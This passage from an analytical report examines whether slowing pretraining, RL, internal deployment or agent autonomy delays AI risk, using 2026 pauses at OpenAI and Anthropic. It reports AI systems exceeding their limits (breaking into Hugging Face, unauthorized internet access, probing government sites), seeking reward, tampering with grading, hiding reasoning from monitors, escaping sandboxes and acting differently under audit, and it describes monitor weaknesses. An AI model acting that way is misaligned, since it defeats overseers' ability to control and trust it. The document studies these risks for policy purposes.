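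If the cap covers only pretraining, a lab can make up for a weaker base model with more RL. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4.5 had a better base than o3, judging by how well each predicted text before RL. After post-training, though, o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A cap set between the two base models would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 ended up more capable.

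Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards small base models with very intensive RL, which he considers more dangerous. His evidence comes from four recent Claude models that went through the same post-training process. In an automated audit, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is suggestive, but four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. Stronger base models also carry a risk. OpenAI found that models built on them can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

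Laws use operation counts as thresholds for safety duties, and the same progress undermines those thresholds. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ misses some highly capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The lower threshold would catch many more models now. But if methods keep improving sixfold a year, they would offset the tenfold cut in about fifteen months (last row of the table), and lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again.

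One remedy is to limit more than the size of training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Lifland is more optimistic than Amodei about capping the total computing that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would cover the experiments and RL that a limit on single runs leaves out, although a company could still get more from the same computing as its methods improved.

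Any such agreement also requires inspectors to find the computers, and efficient training makes that harder. backslashN fears that clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, or may be able to already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the newest methods. That would take 25,000 H100s four months, and a cluster that large would be hard to hide. If methods improve another sixfold over the next year, about 4,000 H100s will be enough to do it in the same time.

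## What does slowing post-training achieve?

A lab can pretrain a model and then delay the post-training that would make it useful. Researchers can study the base model during the delay, whereas delaying pretraining would leave them without the new model to study. But the base model already has abilities that post-training could bring out within weeks.

### How a finished base model improves

If somebody gives Heron's base model a faulty program, it may continue the text with more faulty code. The simplest remedy is fine-tuning, in which the lab trains the model a little further on a small set of chosen examples, such as bug reports followed by good repairs, and Heron learns to respond in the same way. RL can go further because the lab only needs a way to check repairs and nobody has to write them, so Heron can find methods that no person showed it.

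Other gains leave the weights alone. With a code runner, Heron can test its repair and try again if it fails. Supporting software, known as scaffolding, can split a long job into steps and keep notes between them. Heron can also use more computing on each task, by reasoning at greater length or making many attempts. Suppose it solves a certain problem in 10% of attempts (an invented figure), and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

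1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The success rate rises from 10% to 88% without any more training, although the lab pays for 20 attempts.

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure for such gains. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much training computing a lab would need to get the same improvement. If Heron with a web browser scores as well on a test as a version trained with five times the computing but no browser, the browser's gain is 5. They reviewed published results for tools, prompts, scaffolding, better training data and methods of choosing among several answers. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

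If methods improve sixfold a year, a fivefold gain equals almost 11 months of progress, far more than a six-week delay to pretraining. But each figure applies to a particular test. A lab also can't multiply the gains, because two techniques may fix the same weakness. The review also predates the reasoning models that made RL so important.

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that applying RL directly to a finished base model raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 71%. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers took the trained model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. DeepSeek later said that turning its base model into R1 cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model.

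Labs have since put far more computing into RL, but the returns eventually flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured these returns in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Some changes to the training method raised the final level, while many only got the model there sooner. A pause on the steep part of the curve therefore holds back much more improvement than one when the run has nearly levelled off.

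Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RL. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems with hundreds of attempts. This suggests that RL mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Longer training may add new abilities. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes studies that divide RL into two stages. In the first, the model mostly repeats choices it has already explored and builds basic skills. Reasoning ability emerges in the second. If the first stage mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, a lab that stops RL early holds back abilities that someone else with the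 base model could also draw out.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Soon afterwards, OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. After early tests of Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

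OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold at that time. OpenAI was using smaller runs to see how models behaved, and wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the large one. Unlike the two-week pause, this hold had no fixed length, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the evidence was sufficient to end it.

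Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two-week slowdown began. Customers were unlikely to notice it at first. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected new models soon and said the slowdown would affect later releases.

OpenAI had stopped some work earlier, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when it halted runs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Many Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs to the new secure environments first. That order may matter more than the length of the pause, because it lets safety researchers start working with the new model before others do.

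The new monitoring also slows work after the pause ends. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced RL runs. It now required monitoring of all RL and testing that involved tools for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If Heron's lab has a fixed amount of computing for this work and monitors all of it, about five-sixths is left for running Heron.

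The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its newest models, testing them and using them with tools. ChatGPT and the public API continued as usual. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of the models also resumed.

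OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

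Both pauses were short. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year on its capabilities index, OpenAI would have lost about one point if all its progress had stopped for those 25 days. The safeguard work achieved more than such a short delay might suggest. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and Reuters reports that the company fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

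The August improvements did not prevent the September incident, but they may have helped OpenAI catch it. 北京商报 reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. By comparison, Anthropic took about seven months, from January to August, to discover an incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier search had missed it.

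Fast alarms help only if models can't avoid the monitor. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to Reuters. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

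OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved in the September incident. 北京商报 reports that the run's reward system already penalised this kind of escape, and that OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment work. Restarting a run costs far more than pausing it, but a pause would have left the same tendencies in the model's weights.

### What Anthropic slowed

Most of the work Anthropic had paused was already running again when news of its slowdown came out on 1 and 2 September. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after its July incidents, in which models reached real computer systems. It had also briefly stopped its own tests, and both kinds had resumed by the time of the post.

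Anthropic had also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An environment is a task together with its tools and grader, so a lab can withdraw the riskiest ones and continue training on the rest. At the end of August, some were still paused until a person could review them or a better monitor was available. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the company paused training of unreleased models, but Anthropic's own description mentions only the higher-risk environments.

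Anthropic had made other changes before the July incidents. It says it began moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work in April, though 北京商报 presents the move as a response to the summer's incidents. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and RL to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

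In April Anthropic also stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Staff had been creating environments faster than the company could check them. In some runs, Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a grader punishes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, and anyone monitoring the reasoning then loses a warning sign. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* puts the share of affected training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview at about 8%.

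During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the system that runs the environments, and each environment's creators tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as cheating and broken tasks, and returned them to the mix only after fixing them. The company now requires environments to follow an agreed specification.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the two companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted pacing that was predictable and verifiable across the field, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The September incident at OpenAI supports his point about prevention, because the new monitoring raised an alarm only after the model had reached the internet.

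### RL also changes what a model aims for

Pausing RL holds back bad habits as well as abilities, because the same training can produce both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested whether models were learning to please their graders, which is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour. If researchers convince Heron that its grader prefers a certain style of code and Heron adopts it, Heron may be seeking a high score, or it may assume that users like that style too.

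The researchers therefore trained the model on invented documents to make it believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then watched which side it took. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader. This is good evidence that RL can strengthen reward-seeking, though it comes from a single run, and a lab would normally add safety training before releasing a model.

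A habit can spread even if it does nothing to earn the reward. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Suppose Heron makes 100 attempts at a task and half succeed. Thirty of the successful attempts include such notes, compared with 20 of the failures, because Heron's more careful attempts happen to contain them more often. If training makes each successful attempt twice as likely relative to each failure, the share with notes rises from 50% to

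(30 × 2 + 20 × 1) ÷ (50 × 2 + 50 × 1) ≈ 53%

More rounds of the same training would push the share towards 60%, the rate among successful attempts.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. Let *z* be 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the factor by which training changes the weight of that attempt. If the set of possible attempts stays the same, then

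change in the trait's share = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when the trait tends to accompany whatever training rewards. In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.05 by the average *w* of 1.5 gives the same rise of about 3 percentage points. The researchers first tested the equation on a simple model with a fixed list of possible actions. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany reward and rarer if they tended to accompany failure. The researchers then used the equation to track traits in small language models.

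The equation also shows why a pause alone does little for alignment. The notes don't spread while training is stopped, but they spread as fast as before if the lab resumes with the same environments. If the lab first repairs the environments so that notes are equally common in successes and failures, the covariance is zero and training no longer favours them. Anthropic's April freeze probably did more lasting good than a longer pause without repairs would have.

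Cutting the amount of RL may not be enough either. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, predict that more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, even when total compute stays the same. One such strategy is working out what graders reward, which can work everywhere, unlike a trick that fools only one grader. If they are right, a lab that spreads the same RL budget over more kinds of task could make reward-seeking worse.

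As an extreme test, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also interfered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison shows that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much misbehaviour comes from an ordinary mix of environments, in which Anthropic found problems in just over a tenth.

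The same research found that alignment training can substantially reduce cheating and reward-seeking, so stopping all post-training would also stop some of the work that makes a model safer. OpenAI took a more selective approach in August, adding alignment training to more stages of its RL runs while holding back the largest run. It also improved the models that assign rewards and trained its models to be more honest about their actions.

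### The elicitation dilemma

Doing less RL leaves the base model's latent abilities in place, and how easily others can draw them out depends on their access to the model.

| Way to draw out ability | What somebody needs | Who could do it besides the lab |
|---|---|---|
| RL or extensive fine-tuning | The weights, or a training service offered by the lab | Thieves; anyone if the model is open-weight; some customers |
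| Tools and scaffolding | API access | Customers who write software |
| Many attempts | API access and money | Customers with a large enough budget |
| Better prompts | Any access to the model | Anyone who uses it |

Holding back RL works best while the weights are secure and the model is unreleased. DeepSeek's costs suggest that someone who stole the weights could do the missing training for far less than it costs to pretrain a model. Customers using a released model can't normally change its weights, but they can add tools that the lab never tried. Better methods can also accumulate during a long pause in RL, and the lab can apply them to Heron all at once when it resumes.

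Weak elicitation during testing creates a different danger by making a model look safer than it is. Suppose Heron succeeds at one step of a cyberattack in 10% of attempts, as in the earlier example. A tester who gives it one attempt per task reports 10%, and the lab may decide that Heron needs no further safeguards. But an attacker who can make 20 attempts and recognise success completes the step 88% of the time.

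Testers therefore need to try at least as hard as a capable attacker would, with good tools, many attempts and a version of Heron that doesn't refuse. Even then, somebody may find a better technique after the test, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues suggested that labs leave a safety margin. If Heron's lab expects customers to find a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, it could choose safeguards suitable for a model trained with five times as much compute.

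Strong elicitation can make a test dangerous, as it did in Anthropic's July incidents. Anthropic explained that cybersecurity tests encourage models to be persistent and creative in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. A rare action can therefore become likely to happen at least once.

Evaluations need better containment, with elicitation still at full strength. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use sealed environments without internet access by default and to verify the seal before each evaluation. Testers should also check that every task is solvable, because an agent that cannot finish a task often looks for a way around its limits. Prompts should state those limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment, which may be false.

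A lab may still need to stop testing while it repairs its containment, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. If training continues at full speed during that pause, the model becomes more capable while the lab learns less about it. OpenAI avoided this in September by stopping training and testing together. Anthropic partly avoided it by pausing its higher-risk RL environments as well as its cybersecurity tests.

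A careful lab would slow the elicitation that makes models for staff and customers more capable, especially RL on long tasks with powerful tools and graders that nobody has checked. It would keep elicitation at full strength in sealed tests, using a separate copy of the model that few people can access. It would also continue alignment training, since delaying a capable model does little to make it safer if it lacks that training.

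The separate copy may be the most dangerous version of Heron in existence, so the lab has to guard it closely and delete it after the tests. The testers also learn how to make Heron more capable. If they find that three weeks of RL raise its success rate from 10% to 60%, the lab has a tested way to build the product it meant to postpone, and executives under pressure to release something can have it ready in three weeks.

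## What changes if a lab waits before using a new model in its own research?

Much of Heron's work for the lab's own researchers goes into building its successor. If Heron does this work better than the previous model did, the successor arrives sooner and can then speed up work on the model after that. A lab can weaken this feedback by making its researchers wait before they use a new model.

### How a model speeds up its successor

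Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing the work that produces more capable AI systems. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At one end, labs use models to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data, as they have for years. At the other end, "full RSI", a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. No model can do that yet, but Amodei thinks one may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it do so.

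Models currently speed up the development of their successors mostly through ordinary engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. A model can save time like this without being able to design its successor. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially well before AI automated all of it.

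Withholding a model from the public doesn't interrupt this loop. Researchers can use Heron before customers have it, and chips that would have served customers may even become available for experiments. Only Anthropic's own staff use its strongest model, which is from November 2026.

Restricting outsiders' use of a model also doesn't slow the loop in which a lab uses its own models to build better ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned to send some users' requests about advanced AI development to a model weaker than Fable 5 without telling the users. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the lab with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else has access. This rule would slow the loop at the leading lab. But the frontier could still advance, contrary to Howard's claim that it would stand still by definition,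 because a rival could use the model to overtake that lab.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The published figures run from about 1.4 times to 8 times and beyond, mostly because they measure different things.

The largest ones count code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise would mean for a researcher's total output. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code. The Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to combine inputs, then gives

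8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so each researcher gets 2.8 times as much done. The other formulas METR tried also gave more than 2. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that AI doesn't help with anything else. It also concerns people's output, and research needs computing for experiments as well, which faster coding doesn't supply.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) surveyed people about speed and value separately, and the median answers were 3 times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as clearing up old code. Self-reports are also weak evidence. METR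 objected to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its small sample and its framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Tests of particular skills avoid that problem, but each covers only a small part of research. Anthropic asks every new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But people had set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and choosing the goal is often the harder part.

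Anthropic has tested how well models judge what to do next in research. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models to suggest a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

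The most relevant measure here is how fast finished models improve. Based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

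Anthropic's public figure was a little lower. Its August risk report described the gain as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's policy, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

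### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström quotes a description of this wait as "an experiment" and "a first small step". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. It also reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which the newspaper does not name. The word "full" suggests that some staff may have had access sooner.

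Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. His own company waits less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends. The Straits Times attributes this gap to the pressure on labs to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

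As worded, Anthropic's rule restricts only one kind of work, so staff may still test the new model and use it for safety research, security and monitoring. The AI Futures Project would let labs do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. It would ideally make exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to get around. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a stricter rule that would allow only safety testing until the wait is over.

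| Rule | Length of the wait | What the new model may not do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Capabilities research | Any other work, including safety research |
| Amodei's proposed law | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | Help to make future frontier models more capable | Any other work |
| AI Futures Project | Perhaps 9 months | Conduct or assist AI research | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
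| annawang | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Any other work inside the lab | Safety testing |

A narrower ban depends more on how the lab classifies its work. Repairing crashed training jobs is hardly "research", but it brings the next model closer. A team that uses Heron to study why models cheat their graders may find a better way to do reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some practice, to judge from a model's activity whether it was assisting AI research. A rule that allows only safety testing is easier to check, because almost any other use breaks it.

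A lab also has to decide which models count as new. Suppose it updates Heron five times, and each version makes research 4% faster than the last. Each update is small, but together they make research 22% faster. annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements eventually add up to a new model. The wait would start when the lab files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. The lab could keep training those weights during the wait. annawang decided against pausing this training because a pause would give labs a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would pile up during the delay. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version, for instance to counter a model that was already doing damage.

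### What a wait costs in progress

Research doesn't stop during the wait, because staff carry on with the previous model. If the wait lasts *W* days and the new model makes research *r* times as fast as its predecessor does, then

progress lost = *W* × (1 − 1/*r*)

Suppose Heron makes research 1.2 times as fast as the previous model does. In 14 days with the previous model, the lab does work that would have taken 11.7 days with Heron, so it ends up about 2.3 days behind.

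| How much faster research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The time a lab loses by waiting grows with how much the new model would speed up its research, but can never exceed the length of the wait. A waiting period is therefore a mild restriction while each model is only a little better than the last, and a heavy one if AI starts to improve itself quickly. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage of the rule, because anyone who doubts that rapid self-improvement is coming should expect very little delay and so has little reason to oppose it.

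None of the published figures measures *r*, which compares the new model with the one before it. METR's doubling compares recent progress with an earlier period, but it can be roughly converted. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. If that gain built up over four or five models, each made research between 1.8^(1/5) ≈ 1.12 and 1.8^(1/4) ≈ 1.16 times as fast as its predecessor did. On those figures, a 14-day wait currently sets Anthropic's research back by one and a half to two days. That delay could grow soon, since Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

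The delays add up because the lab waits again with every new model. Häggström assumes six more generations before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and calculates that the company's rule delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He acknowledges that even this figure is generous, because it assumes that no research happens during the waits. If using each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, six waits delay progress by only 14 days. If it makes research twice as fast, they delay it by 42.

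Forecasts that include the whole feedback loop fall in the same range. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up while AI automates its own development, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock forecast that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. These delays are much longer than the progress lost in a single wait at today's speed-ups, because the lab has to wait repeatedly and because later models improve on their predecessors by more. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures for the longer waits also assume, generously, that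 the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Even so, the short wait compares well with Anthropic's other slowdown, a six-week delay to pretraining. In Lifland's model, that delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, so a 14-day wait kept in place throughout would postpone them several times as long. It would also cost the lab much less, because the lab could keep training and selling its models.

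Very long waits are more powerful than the table suggests. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in November, so under a nine-month rule its researchers would be using a model several generations old. If they were three generations behind and each generation made research 1.2 times as fast, they would work at

1 ÷ 1.2³ ≈ 58%

of the speed they could reach with the newest model. A 90-day wait could have a little of the same effect whenever the next model was ready before the last one had finished waiting.

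### What the lab can learn while it waits

A waiting period lets the lab examine a model before the model has any influence on its successor, which is a better reason to have one than slowing progress by a few days. If Heron is misaligned and starts work the day it finishes training, it could pass its aims on to the next model before anyone has properly tested Heron. The AI Futures Project values its proposed lag partly because it delays the point at which models can do this. With a lag of nine months, the public would often have a model before the lab's researchers could use it, and outsiders would have had time to find some of its faults.

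How much two weeks of testing can find depends on the fault. Suppose that Heron tries to disable a monitor once in every 10,000 tasks, and the lab runs 1,000 test tasks a day. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^14,000 ≈ 75%

after 14 days, and 99.8% after 60. The lab could get the same result in two weeks by running about 4,300 tasks a day, so for faults like this, a larger testing budget is as good as a longer wait. But some problems take time to develop. annawang mentions those that arise in large groups of agents, on long tasks, or in models with memory. If an agent behaves well for a month and then badly because of what it has stored in its memory, extra computers won't reveal that in two weeks. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the incident with Claude Opus 4.6, which is a warning against expecting much from the first fortnight. This is a stronger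 argument for 60 or 90 days than the extra days of lost progress are.

Anthropic's wait also ends on a set date. If the tests are unfinished or hard to interpret on day 15, the rule doesn't stop researchers from using the model. Amodei's legal proposal is better in this respect, because the agency could lengthen the wait. annawang, too, considers a version that ends only once the lab meets some condition.

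Another objection is that safety researchers may lose the better tool too. They keep it under Anthropic's rule but would lose it under annawang's, and that loss could be significant. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

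Models are less useful for deciding which safety research to do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% for guessing. A ban that included safety research would therefore mainly slow the experiments, and by no more than the table shows for capabilities research with the same speed-up.

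Under Anthropic's narrower ban, people building safeguards can use Heron for two weeks while capabilities researchers work with the older model. In the earlier example, the dangerous capability arrives about two days later and the safeguards, if anything, slightly earlier. Few other slowdowns have this advantage. It shortens the time without protection a little, provided the lab can keep the two kinds of research apart.

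## What does limiting the autonomy of AI agents achieve?

Once researchers can use Heron, the lab still has to decide how freely it may work. The same model can draft a repair for an engineer to check or install the repair while everyone is asleep. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers let it operate without its user, and argues that designers can set this independently of the model's capability.

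### What a lab can set

Heron's lab can decide which tools the agent has and which networks and accounts it can reach. The lab can also decide how long Heron works before anyone looks at the results, how many copies work together, and which actions need a person's approval.

Feng and colleagues use "agency" for what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. Giving an agent a browser, a code runner and the company's passwords gives it a lot of agency, but it still has little autonomy if it asks for approval before every step.

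The difference matters most for actions that nobody can undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that approval rules determine who must agree to an action, while reversibility depends on the action itself. If Heron emails the wrong invoice to 10,000 customers, nobody can recall the emails, even if an engineer approved them. Removing the email tool is safer than adding an approval step that a tired engineer might click through.

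### One repair at five levels

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. Suppose a fault in the lab's billing software charges some customers twice.

| Level | The engineer's role | How the repair gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer finds the fault and writes the repair. Heron suggests code on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the work. The engineer can take over Heron's part at any time. |
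| 3 | Consultant | Heron plans and writes the repair, and asks for advice along the way. The engineer can request changes. |
| 4 | Approver | Heron works alone. It asks only when it gets stuck or wants to do something consequential, such as changing the live system. |
| 5 | Observer | Heron repairs the live system. The engineer can read the log and press an emergency stop. |

A single product can cover several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) places OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. The levels don't measure danger directly. Feng and colleagues note that an agent at level 4 may be about as risky as one at level 5 if it needs only a simple approval.

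### What the limit changes

Limiting autonomy leaves Heron's abilities as they are but lets fewer of its mistakes do damage. A rough formula shows how:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *h*

*N* is the number of actions Heron takes, and *p* is the chance that each one is dangerous. *q* is the share of dangerous actions that a person or a monitor stops, and *h* is the average harm from the rest. Shorter shifts and fewer agents lower *N*, approvals and monitoring raise *q*, and removing tools or accounts lowers *h*. *p* depends mostly on the model, so it stays roughly the same until the lab retrains the model. The formula treats dangerous actions as accidents, but if a misaligned model tries to avoid notice, *q* may be lowest for the most harmful actions.

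Limiting agents' autonomy is therefore more a safeguard than a delay. It lowers the risk at a given capability level for as long as the limit holds.

A lab can also limit its agents' autonomy within hours, because it doesn't have to train anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how, on 20 July 2026, the company shut down the container service it used in training to run code in separate compartments, after agents had compromised its research systems. It then restored the service with extra restrictions. RL training fell sharply while teams adapted their work, so getting back to normal took much longer than switching the service off.

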